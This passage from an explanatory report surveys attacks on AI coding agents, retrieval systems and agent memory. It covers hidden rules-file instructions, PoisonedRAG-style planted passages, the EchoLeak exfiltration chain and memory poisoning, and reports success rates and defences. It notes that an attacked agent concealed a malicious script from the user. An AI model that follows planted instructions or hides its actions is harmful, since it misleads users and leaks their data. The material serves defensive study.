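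In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) demonstrated this attack in March 2025 for the company Pillar Security, which named it "Rules File Backdoor". The altered rules file looked harmless because its additional instructions were written in Unicode characters that a model can read but a screen doesn't display. When Pillar's researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, the page it produced loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. Cursor's reply didn't mention the script because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The same approach worked in GitHub Copilot.

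Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and GitHub said that users must review Copilot's suggestions. On May 1, GitHub began to show a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps against hidden text, but not against a hostile instruction in plain view in a long file that nobody reads. Repairs are also harder than for the retailer, which has only one prompt to restore. Copies of a project usually keep the altered file, so every developer with a copy must find and replace that file.

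Karliner's demonstration shows that the attack can work but doesn't provide a success rate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured one in *Your AI, My Shell*. They inserted 314 different instructions into rule files, each meant to make the agent run an unauthorized command on the developer's computer, and then asked the agent to refactor (reorganize) a project's code. In Cursor's automatic mode, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project.

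On one of the five projects, they also compared editors and models:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic choice | 83.4% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

The same model was considerably safer in Copilot than in Cursor. Of the two models, Gemini was easier to attack in Cursor but harder to attack in Copilot, so the software around a model seems to affect safety as much as the model does.

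The wording of the inserted text mattered too. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, removing parts of the framing that presented the command as a legitimate first step reduced successes to one or none. Rewording the developer's request made little difference.

Liu and colleagues let both editors run commands without asking the developer, as many developers do, and ran each test only once. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a matching command, even if the command didn't finish. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks fully achieved the attacker's goal. They tested mid-2025 versions of the editors, and both have changed since.

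Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack with a less conspicuous goal in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. Programs rely on packages, ready-made code that they download from a public index. The altered rule file makes the agent replace a well-known package with the attacker's imitation, which does the same job but also runs hidden code. Across five open models in the OpenHands agent, the agent imported the imitation in an average of 79.29% of the tasks for which it would otherwise have chosen the real package. Counting only cases in which the finished program ran and triggered the hidden code, the average was 67.68%.

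These rates come from instructions that a language model rewrote over up to 20 rounds, in a process that kept the versions that worked best on a test agent. Wang and colleagues highlight a more than fivefold improvement over a handwritten attack, which averaged 14.99%. Their average is less than double that of the best competing method, an older automated search called TAP, which averages about 45% across the same results.

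The weak result for handwritten text seems to conflict with Guo and Cai's finding that plain orders work everywhere. The results probably differ because Guo and Cai tested the orders in fairly short prompts with one simple task, whereas a coding agent's context also contains a long rule file and descriptions of many tools. An attacker should therefore succeed more easily by changing one line of the retailer's short prompt than by adding a line to a long rule file.

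Wang and colleagues used a private copy of the package index, and their hidden code only printed a message. They also turned off the agents' requests for confirmation. In the main experiment, they tuned each instruction on the same agent and model they then attacked, which a real attacker may not be able to do. However, they report that the instructions also worked on other combinations of agent and model.

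## How planted documents change retrieved answers

An attacker needs write access to the retailer's system prompt to change it. Adding a document to the collection that the assistant searches can be much easier, because many people are supposed to contribute to it. Suppose the retailer also sells goods from outside merchants, who write their own product pages, and the application indexes those pages along with the returns policy. A merchant can then plant a false passage in its own product page without any unauthorized access.

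A planted passage changes an answer only if the application retrieves it for the attacker's chosen question, called the target question, and the model acts on the passage.

### How a planted passage gets into the context

The application keeps only the *k* passages most similar to the question. If sₖ is the score of the *k*-th best genuine passage, the application retrieves a planted passage *p* for a question *q* when

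sim(q, p) > sₖ

In this example, with invented scores, a customer asks how long she has to return opened headphones, and *k* is 3.

| Passage | Score | Rank before planting | Rank after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page: customers have 12 months to return opened headphones | 0.88 | – | 1 |
| Returns policy: condition of opened goods | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| Help page: packing headphones for return | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
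| Returns policy: 30-day deadline | 0.74 | 3 | 4 (left out) |

The planted page needs a score above 0.74 to be retrieved. It scores 0.88 and displaces the passage with the real deadline, so the false deadline is the only one the model receives. If *k* were 4, the model would receive both deadlines and have to choose between them.

A large collection offers little protection against a planted page, because the page only has to compete with the few passages relevant to the question. If the question is about headphones, a million passages about garden furniture will score low.

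### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out these two conditions and built what they describe as the first attack of this kind on RAG. They tested it on three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, taken from Wikipedia and the web. For each collection, they chose 100 target questions with short factual answers. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers planted five short texts supporting it, the same number of texts that the application retrieved per question.

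With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, the smallest of the three collections. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO.

Each planted text has one part for each condition. A language model writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, and the researchers put the target question in front of it to raise the similarity score. They also tested the parts separately on Natural Questions:

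| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

The application always retrieved planted documents that contained only the question, but these gave the model nothing false to report. Documents that contained only the passage often misled the model, but the application failed to retrieve about half of them.

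In the main version of the attack, the attacker can't read the collection or query the model, and doesn't know which embedding model the search uses. They must know roughly what people will ask and be able to add texts to the collection. The exact wording of the questions matters less, since success on Natural Questions fell only to 87% when GPT-4 rephrased them.

The application retrieved the planted texts for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of those answers changed. A retailer that checks its assistant with a standard list of questions would probably find nothing wrong unless the list included the target question.

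### What the 97% depends on

Five texts were planted and five were retrieved, so the retrieved texts usually contained little except the false answer. Zou and colleagues then varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time with three planted texts and 44% to 54% of the time with one, depending on the collection.

Even that is a high rate for one false text against four genuine ones. But the genuine texts may not always have contained the right answer. Without any attack, the assistant answered only 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so the evidence against the false text was probably weak in some cases.

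Retrieving more texts weakened the attack but didn't stop it. When the application retrieved 50 texts per HotpotQA question, about five of which were planted, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

The automatic scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any response that contained the false answer. GPT-4 had set some of the false passages in an "alternate universe", and in one case the model repeated this and then gave the correct answer for the real world, which was still scored as a success. When the researchers checked the responses by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

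Zou and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. Later work has therefore had to test whether the attack works on newer models, with a single planted document, and against a more elaborate search.

### One planted document among genuine ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question, stating that many sources are out of date and that the latest information supports the false answer. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also plant a single document, but it relies on a chain of supporting evidence and authoritative language. They argue that earlier attacks either needed several documents, which makes them easier to notice, or worked only on simple questions.

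Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested CorruptRAG on GPT-5-mini, a model from 2025, with 921 of the Natural Questions. Korn kept only questions for which the ten passages normally retrieved included a relevant genuine source. The planted document therefore usually had to compete with correct evidence. Korn compared CorruptRAG with a plain false passage that had no special wording, and ran both against four designs:

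- Standard RAG puts ten passages into one request.
- In agentic RAG, the model decides what to search for and can search again.
- In a debate, a separate copy of the model reads each passage, and the copies then discuss their answers.
- A recursive language model writes code to sort through a much larger context, typically about 2,600 passages.

The table covers only questions that each design answered correctly without an attack, and only cases in which the planted passage reached the context.

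| Design | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Standard RAG was still vulnerable with the newer model. A plain false passage misled it about half the time, close to PoisonedRAG's rate with one planted text out of five, although the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Three of the designs retrieved the plain passage for only about 61.5% of questions, but they retrieved CorruptRAG's text, which starts with the target question, almost every time.

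Once the planted text was in the context, the claim that other sources were outdated had a large effect on the answer. This is a problem for the retailer because genuine policy updates also contain this claim. If the returns deadline changes from 60 days to 30, the retailer should state on the new page that the old deadline no longer applies, and the assistant should rely on that statement.

The design of the system around the model also affects how well it resists a false passage, but Korn's results don't show why. The recursive model had thousands of genuine passages alongside the false one, so it may have done better because of the extra evidence, the way it processes the text, or both. The debate figures are less useful because Korn's version of the debate system failed to answer 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

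An agent can look for a second source, which probably explains some of its resistance. Zou and colleagues also found a lower attack success rate against an early agent, 72% on Natural Questions. But Korn planted only one document per question and didn't adapt it to the design being attacked. An attacker who expects an agent to look for confirmation could plant the confirmation too.

Customers would rarely get a warning. Under CorruptRAG, standard RAG gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 7.5% of cases. The true share is probably about half that, because the model that graded the answers tended to count warnings that weren't there.

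Korn's questions concern facts in Wikipedia, which GPT-5-mini may have learned in training and could use to reject a false passage. It would not have learned a retailer's private returns policy, so the attack might work better on questions about that policy. The choice of model could also matter, since Korn cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems based on Anthropic's Claude were markedly more resistant than others.

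### Chunking and reranking

Many applications add a reranker, which neither PoisonedRAG nor Korn's standard design included. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. It is slower than comparing embeddings, so the application uses it only on the best matches from the first search.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% when the application only retrieved texts to 12–17% after they added a reranker and cut documents into small pieces (chunking). They think chunking separates parts of the planted text that need to stay together, and that rerankers rank pieces higher when they answer the question on their own.

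They then designed CRCP, an attack for the full system. It adjusts the planted text so that the text still makes sense when an application cuts it at different points and scores well with a reranker. The attack succeeded more than 88% of the time in the same comparison. In the hardest setting, with 128-character pieces and embeddings that took the whole document into account, it succeeded about 70% to 77% of the time.

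The main version of CRCP requires more knowledge than PoisonedRAG. The attacker needs openly available models similar to the target's to test and adjust the text. Without the part that handles the reranker, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%.

Some of Nie and colleagues' figures are hard to interpret. They used chunks of 128 to 512 characters, and a typical PoisonedRAG text should fit into the largest chunks, so chunking alone probably can't explain the whole fall. In the retrieval-only test on Natural Questions, GPT-4o under PoisonedRAG gave the correct answer 32.6% of the time and the attacker's answer 88.2% of the time. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so some responses probably contained both answers and counted as successful attacks even though they might not have misled a reader.

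A reranker is still useful to the retailer if it stops merchants who copy an old attack, but the results for CRCP suggest it won't stop a merchant who has prepared for it. The early 97% success rate is a poor estimate for current systems in general. Success can be far lower when there are genuine sources and a reranker, although some attacks designed for those conditions recover most of the lost success.

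### False facts and hidden instructions

All the planted texts described so far contain false information, which the model repeats as fact. In indirect prompt injection, the planted text contains an instruction instead. A merchant's page might contain an instruction for the assistant to recommend that merchant's headphones whatever the customer asks, or to request the customer's card number.

False information can also lead to a harmful action. If the retailer's assistant retrieves a false policy that gives customers 12 months to return opened headphones, it may issue a refund in the eleventh month while still following the operator's rule to apply the returns policy.

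Zou and colleagues compared planting false information with planting instructions that told the model which answer to give. On Natural Questions, the instructions succeeded 62% of the time and the false information 97%. Part of this gap arose because the search retrieved 73% of the instructions but 96% of the false passages. On HotpotQA, where the search retrieved almost all of both, the gap was much smaller (93% and 99%).

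A prompt injection filter can detect text that addresses the model or tries to override its instructions, such as an order to ignore the system prompt. But a planted sentence like "Customers may return opened headphones within 12 months" contains no order and would be ordinary in a genuine policy. The filter could detect that it is false only by comparing it with the retailer's real deadline. Checking who wrote the passage may be more useful than examining its wording.

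Other filters look for statistical signs of planted text, but published tests may overstate how well they work. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do. A filter can learn to spot that repetition without getting better at recognising false information.

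Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts. This raised the share of planted texts missed by RAGuard, a filter they rebuilt for the test, from 19.1% to 76.3%. The application still retrieved 93% of the texts, much more than the 48% Zou and colleagues found for passages without the question. The two tests probably used different search methods, so an attacker can't be sure how much leaving the question out would reduce retrieval.

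Stricter filters can also remove genuine documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a filter that looks for contradictions between retrieved passages wrongly blocked 42% of the clean ones. That could be a serious problem for a retailer whose collection contains several versions of its policies. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how often the filter blocked clean documents at the setting intended for real use.

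Kumar and Sahaym's study excludes well-written falsehoods from legitimate sources. The merchant's page is one of these, because the merchant has a real account and permission to publish.

When a customer complains that the assistant promised her 12 months, the retailer may assume that the model made it up. OWASP recommends recording which passages went into each request, so that an investigator can tell an invented answer from one that a document supplied. The record should identify each passage and its version but leave out the text, since the record could leak. With a second record of who added or changed each document, the retailer can trace the 12-month deadline to the merchant. The retailer also has to check the assistant's saved notes, because a false deadline stored there can return in later sessions after the page is gone.

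### EchoLeak

A planted document can also cause *other* documents to leak. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. By Aim Security's account, an attack would work as follows:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. The email reads as if it were addressed to the employee, which helps it get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
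2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, even if the employee never opened the email.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts internal data into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's browser automatically requests an image from that address, and the request carries the data to the outsider.

The attacker does not need access to the company's files. The email only has to enter the same context as the files and meet the same two conditions as a false returns policy. An attacker could make retrieval more likely by covering many subjects in one long email.

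As with Alice's reply to Bob, checking the employee's own access rights wouldn't have prevented the leak. The attack also needed a way to send data out, so blocking the automatic image request would have stopped this version even if the model had followed the instructions.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak vulnerability critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is good evidence that an email could make a widely used assistant disclose internal data, but it isn't evidence that anyone lost data this way.

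### Planted instructions on public websites

People have also planted instructions outside security research. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers on a public preprint site, written by researchers at 14 institutions. The instructions, in white or very small type, told AI tools to give the papers positive reviews.

These were real attempts, but Nikkei's count doesn't show that any of them changed a review. A reviewer may have read the paper without AI, or the model may not have followed the hidden instructions. The sample is also small and comes from one site, so it is weak evidence of how common such instructions are on the web.

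Estimates of what attackers *could* change are even weaker evidence. Zou and colleagues cite a study which found that an attacker could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but the study didn't find that anyone had altered those pages to mislead an AI application.

To confirm harm, an investigator would need the planted text, a record that an application retrieved it, and an answer or action that it changed. A web search usually finds only the text. The other two are in the operator's logs, if the operator keeps any.

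## How false entries in agent memory persist

If the assistant has saved a note about the merchant's false 12-month returns deadline, the deadline can remain in memory after the page it came from is taken down. A single page or chat message can be enough if the application saves the false statement and later reads it back.

### The memory cycle

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe agent memory as a cycle of two operations. When a session ends, the application updates the memory:

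new memory = U(old memory, session record)

The session record contains the user's request, the model's messages, and the agent's tool calls with their results. U stands for whatever the memory system does with this record. It may store the whole session, have a model extract a few facts, or merge new details into an old note. When the next request arrives, the application searches the memory before the model starts work:

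retrieved context = ρ(memory, new request)

Here ρ is the retrieval method. It may be a similarity search like the one for documents, a separate model that picks relevant notes, or a rule that always includes certain notes.

Suppose someone tells the retailer's support assistant on Monday that customers now have 12 months to return opened headphones. When the session ends, a model summarises it, and the application stores "opened headphones: 12 months to return" in a memory that all customers share. On Thursday, another customer asks to return headphones she opened eleven months ago. Her request resembles the note, so the application adds the note to the context, and the assistant grants the refund. After this session, the model writes another summary, and the application stores a second note that the assistant accepted a return after eleven months.

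The attacker took no part in Thursday's conversation. The note had no effect between the two sessions because nobody asked about anything similar. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes a false entry that likewise stays dormant until an everyday request, such as one to send an email, triggers it. The memory system may summarise, merge or delete the entry in the meantime, so its chance of retrieval depends on the system's design as well as the attacker's wording.

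### Three kinds of manipulation

OWASP distinguishes three kinds of memory manipulation and recommends separate controls for each:

- In-context manipulation affects the session in which the hostile text appears. This is ordinary prompt injection, and it ends with the session unless the application saves something from it.
- Persistent memory poisoning corrupts a store that later sessions read, such as the retailer's shared notes.
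- Cross-session state persistence means that hostile text survives from one session into the next, through shared memory or any other channel that carries information forward. A handover summary that the application attaches to a customer's next chat would be such a channel.

The invented returns policy in OWASP's example fits all three kinds in turn as it moves from one support request into the shared store and then into other customers' sessions. The second and third kinds overlap because one describes where the false text is and the other describes how it passed between sessions. The distinction still helps with repairs, because the note remains after Monday's chat is closed, and deleting the note doesn't clear a handover summary that repeats it.

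### How a false statement becomes a note

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels through which an agent can write to memory. In the most direct one, the agent follows an instruction in its context to remember something and stores exactly that. In the second, the system prompt contains a standing policy to keep useful information, and the model decides what qualifies. The third is compaction, in which the model condenses the history when the context fills up or the session ends, and the application saves the summary. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

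Only the direct channel needs an instruction that a filter could look for. The customer on Monday never asked the assistant to remember anything, but a model with a vague policy to keep useful information may still save the false deadline because a returns deadline is useful.

A saved procedure can be particularly hard to correct. Dash and colleagues describe agents that revise a procedure after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. If the retailer's agent learned a refund procedure that omits the receipt check, the omission would cause no error, and later revisions would build on it. This is an inference from the agents' design. The researchers tested only one follow-up session per attack, so they didn't measure how a procedure changes over many revisions.

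### Writing, retrieval and use

A false note does harm only if the application writes it, later retrieves it, and the model acts on it. If each rate counts only the cases that got past the step before, the overall rate is their product:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". Take three invented rates, 90% for writing, 50% for retrieval and 60% for use:

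0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

An attack that writes its note to memory in nine out of ten attempts would then affect about a quarter of later requests, so a high write rate does not imply a high rate of harm.

The 27% chance applies to a single later request, but one note can affect many. Once the note exists, each related request has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of going wrong. If five customers ask about headphones and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets the false deadline is 0.9 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 75%. Real outcomes would be less independent because similar questions tend to succeed or fail together.

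It's also wrong to multiply the best rates for each step from different tests. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four published attacks on four memory systems and found that the steps interfere with one another. Attackers often adapt the false text to the requests they expect, so that the application will retrieve it. This adaptation lowered the average writing rate from 59.4% to 47.3%, apparently because it made the falsehood less likely to survive. The memory systems' rewriting then lowered the retrieval rate, from 93.1% for attack text put straight into memory to 77.9% for text the systems had processed. Zang and colleagues' method, which adjusts the text for all three steps at once, raised the final success rate by 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier attack.

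### What the experiments count

The first attacks on agent memory required more access than most outsiders have. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues placed hostile entries directly in an agent's memory or document store. They report average success above 80% on each of three agents, with fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. MINJA, which Dong, Xu and colleagues present in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), needs only ordinary queries. The agent saves the harmful records, which then mislead other users. Zang and colleagues point out that this works only if the victim's agent reads the memory where the attacker's records are saved.

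Three experiments from 2026 assume a weaker attacker, who can't see the memory or take part in later sessions and controls only something the agent reads. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call their attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory lies dormant until a later conversation. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. MemoryDojo follows a single piece of hostile text through sequences of up to 60 tasks.

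| | Pulipaka and colleagues | Dash and colleagues (MPBench) | Yang and colleagues (MemoryDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the false text arrives | A document or page that the user gives the assistant | Data that the agent reads during a task | One tool result, usually in the first task |
| What writes to memory | The model, or a separate memory manager | One of two agents, OpenClaw or HERMES | One of five memory systems, after every session |
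| Main models | Six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
| What counts as written | A note with the attacker's meaning | A note with the same instruction | Any recognisable part of the text |
| How the later effect is counted | Share of sessions affected, given that the note was retrieved | Share of sessions affected, given that the note was written | Share of all later tasks affected |

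Because of these differences, some of the figures are less comparable than they look. Dash and colleagues use "attack success" to measure only whether a note was written to memory. Their "retrieval success" is the share of written notes that changed the agent's later behaviour, so it combines retrieval and use. MemoryDojo's writing rates are likely to be high in any case, because the memory system processes every session and a surviving fragment counts as a successful write.

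### How often agents write false notes

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find one reusable wording that could carry any false memory. They inserted it into 700 documents, such as news articles, court decisions and code, and had an assistant answer a question about each document. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's opinions or circumstances, such as a preferred brand, and 200 concerned how an agent should carry out tasks. The table gives the share that entered memory.

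| Model | Opinions, model writes | Opinions, manager writes | Tasks, model writes | Tasks, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

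The two rates in the paper's summary, 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi K2.6, come from the column most favourable to the attacker. When a separate manager decides what to save, the model usually has to include the false memory in its answer, and the manager then has to save it. The figure for DeepSeek in the first column is uncertain, because Pulipaka and colleagues give it as 82.2% in their discussion instead.

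The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. An older attack, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, worked on GPT-5.5 4.2% of the time under the same conditions in which the newer attack worked 99.8% of the time. On DeepSeek, the older attack worked 79.0% of the time. An attacker who simply writes a false statement into a document would therefore probably succeed much less often than the newer attack on some models.

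In the cases on opinions where Claude had the memory tool but saved nothing, it openly refused 41.9% of the time. In the examples of these refusals that the researchers print, it told the user about the instruction in the document. The other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the instruction, so the user didn't learn of the attempt.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to imitate each company's assistant, sometimes using leaked or reconstructed system prompts. GPT-5.5's near-perfect writing rate fell when they put the model in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, so these rates depend on both the model and its surrounding software. They also tried attacks on the real websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, so Claude's result doesn't contradict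 its low rates in the table. The test confirms that deployed assistants can save false memories, but it doesn't measure how often they would.

In MPBench, the average writing rate was 50.46%, with 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for HERMES. One class of attack, which closely resembles Monday's claim about headphones, presents a false fact as ordinary policy and includes no instruction to save it. HERMES saved the false fact in 64.50% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.33%. Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference comes from the software. Dash and colleagues attribute it to HERMES's looser policy on what to keep and to a low threshold for compaction.

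### How often a false note changes later behaviour

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether false memories were retrieved and used in new sessions that did not include the original document. A manager model retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

Once the false memory was in the context of a related request, it affected 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek) of conversations about opinions and 60% (Claude) to 89% (Gemini) of agent tasks. The agent-task range also appears in the paper's summary and is described in the introduction as a retrieval rate, but it measures use after retrieval.

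Multiplying the three rates gives about 50% for GPT-5.5 and false opinions (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54) and about 4% for Claude and agent tasks (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). Claude acted on most of the false task memories it was given, but it seldom saved one. For related requests, Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates from 41.0% to 73.9% for opinions and from 3.0% to 66.0% for tasks. For unrelated requests, no combined rate exceeds 5%.

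That protection against unrelated requests depends on the retrieval method. The researchers also tried a similarity search that always returns the five closest notes from a pool of 40 to 60, however poor the match. It retrieved false task memories for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests, compared with 13% to 18% for the manager model. Requiring a minimum similarity score, or using a model that can return nothing, would probably have kept many of these memories out.

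MPBench's second rate, 41.05%, is the average share of written notes that changed the agent's response to one related request in a later session. Like the average writing rate, it describes neither agent well, because the gap between them is even larger here, with 17.40% for OpenClaw and 64.70% for HERMES. HERMES loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool to retrieve it. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

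How often an attack gets a note saved can be a misleading measure of its overall success, as two attacks on OpenClaw show. OpenClaw saved a note in 67.89% of cases when the hostile text made saving conditional on a reply that users often give, such as agreeing to a suggestion. A plain instruction to remember something worked only 18.25% of the time. But the plain instruction's notes changed later behaviour in 44.23% of cases, compared with 13.79% for the conditional attack's notes, so the overall success rates were similar, at about 8% for the plain instruction and 9% for the conditional attack.

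MPBench's figures could be too low or too high for a real deployment. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers supplied the hostile text in a labelled block and told the agent that the text was untrusted, which a real tool may not do. They also tested only one model.

### How the memory system affects the result

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems over many tasks. The attacker's goals included getting the agent to send an email, transfer $10 and recommend a particular hotel. An automated search used separate practice tasks to adapt the hostile text to each memory system. The table gives the results for sequences in which all tasks came from one area, such as banking.

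| Memory system | Main form of memory | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Used when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on sessions | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Letta | Notes that are always included, plus searchable archives | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of sessions | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
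| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

The retrieval column already includes the cases where nothing was written, so multiplying it by the next column gives the share of later tasks affected.

Graphiti had the highest writing rate but the smallest effect. It stores complete records of sessions, but its search returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking sequence that the researchers inspected, the record contained the hostile text verbatim, but the retrieved facts left it out.

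The attack's effect also depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash in place of GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta retrieved the hostile text in every later task, but the text affected only 15.1% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the attack affected between 7.8% and 21.0% of later tasks before the automated search improved the text. That range is probably a better guide to what a less determined attacker could achieve.

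### Copies of the false note

After Thursday's refund, the retailer's memory contains two notes that support the false deadline. Yang and colleagues call it *persistence* when the original note stays in memory, and *propagation* when a later session creates a new note containing the malicious text or adds that text to a harmless note.

Of the later A-MEM sessions that retrieved the hostile text, 37.2% received only original notes, 13.3% received only copies, and 49.6% received both. Even if someone had deleted the original notes just before retrieval, the text would still have reached the model in about 63% of these sessions. The researchers had left retrieved notes out of the session record so that the system wouldn't save them again. The copies probably arose because the agent repeated the hostile instruction in its own messages or carried it out.

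A copy may also be more persuasive than the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make an instruction look like an established requirement. Thursday's note would be especially hard for an employee to spot because it accurately records a refund the assistant granted. To undo the damage, the retailer has to trace which later notes depended on Monday's, not just delete one entry.

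### Longer histories and fuller memories

In sequences that mixed banking, travel, office work and messaging, the share of tasks affected by a false entry fell with distance from the original session in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15% even after more than 30 tasks, probably because Letta includes its core notes in every request.

Most of these tests began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the mixed sequences after loading an average of 48 harmless conversations into each memory. The hostile text now had more competition, and the share of affected tasks fell in every system:

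| Memory system | Empty at the start | After harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no effect. Yang and colleagues think the existing notes influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory, so the hostile text mostly didn't reach it. An operator can't conclude from one test that a memory system is safe or unsafe in general.

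The low rates per task can still add up over time. With Memora, 5.3% of later tasks were affected, but 45.2% of the sequences included at least one affected task. A retailer whose customers share one memory may handle more related requests in a day than any of these sequences did. But its memory might also hold many genuine notes about returns, which would compete with the false one more directly than general conversations do.

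### Attempts on the public web

Companies have already tried to plant notes in the memory of people's AI assistants. In a February report, Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a button for summarising the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled request, which also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

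This method has an advantage over text hidden in a document because the visitor's click puts the instruction in the user's message, where the role markers label it as the user's own request. A model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages may still follow this one, since people do ask their assistants to remember things.

Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. Free software for building buttons with such links is marketed as a way to get cited more often by AI.

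These are attempts, and Microsoft didn't measure their effect on users. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after such a click is invented. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

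The report calls the technique "already widespread", but 50 prompts are hard to interpret without knowing how many links the researchers examined. Email traffic would also miss buttons that appear only on websites. Of the three steps, Microsoft counted only attempts at writing. Estimating a rate of harm would also require knowing how many notes the assistants saved, how often they retrieved them, and how their recommendations differ from those they make without the notes.

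## How augmentation data is protected

The retailer can't rely on its assistant to protect every secret or recognise every false note, but it can limit the damage when the assistant fails. It can rebuild the application in steps, each of which blocks some attacks and leaves others open. Instructions against disclosure are only a small part of this defence, because they reduce prompt extraction but don't stop it.

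### Passwords and limits in ordinary code

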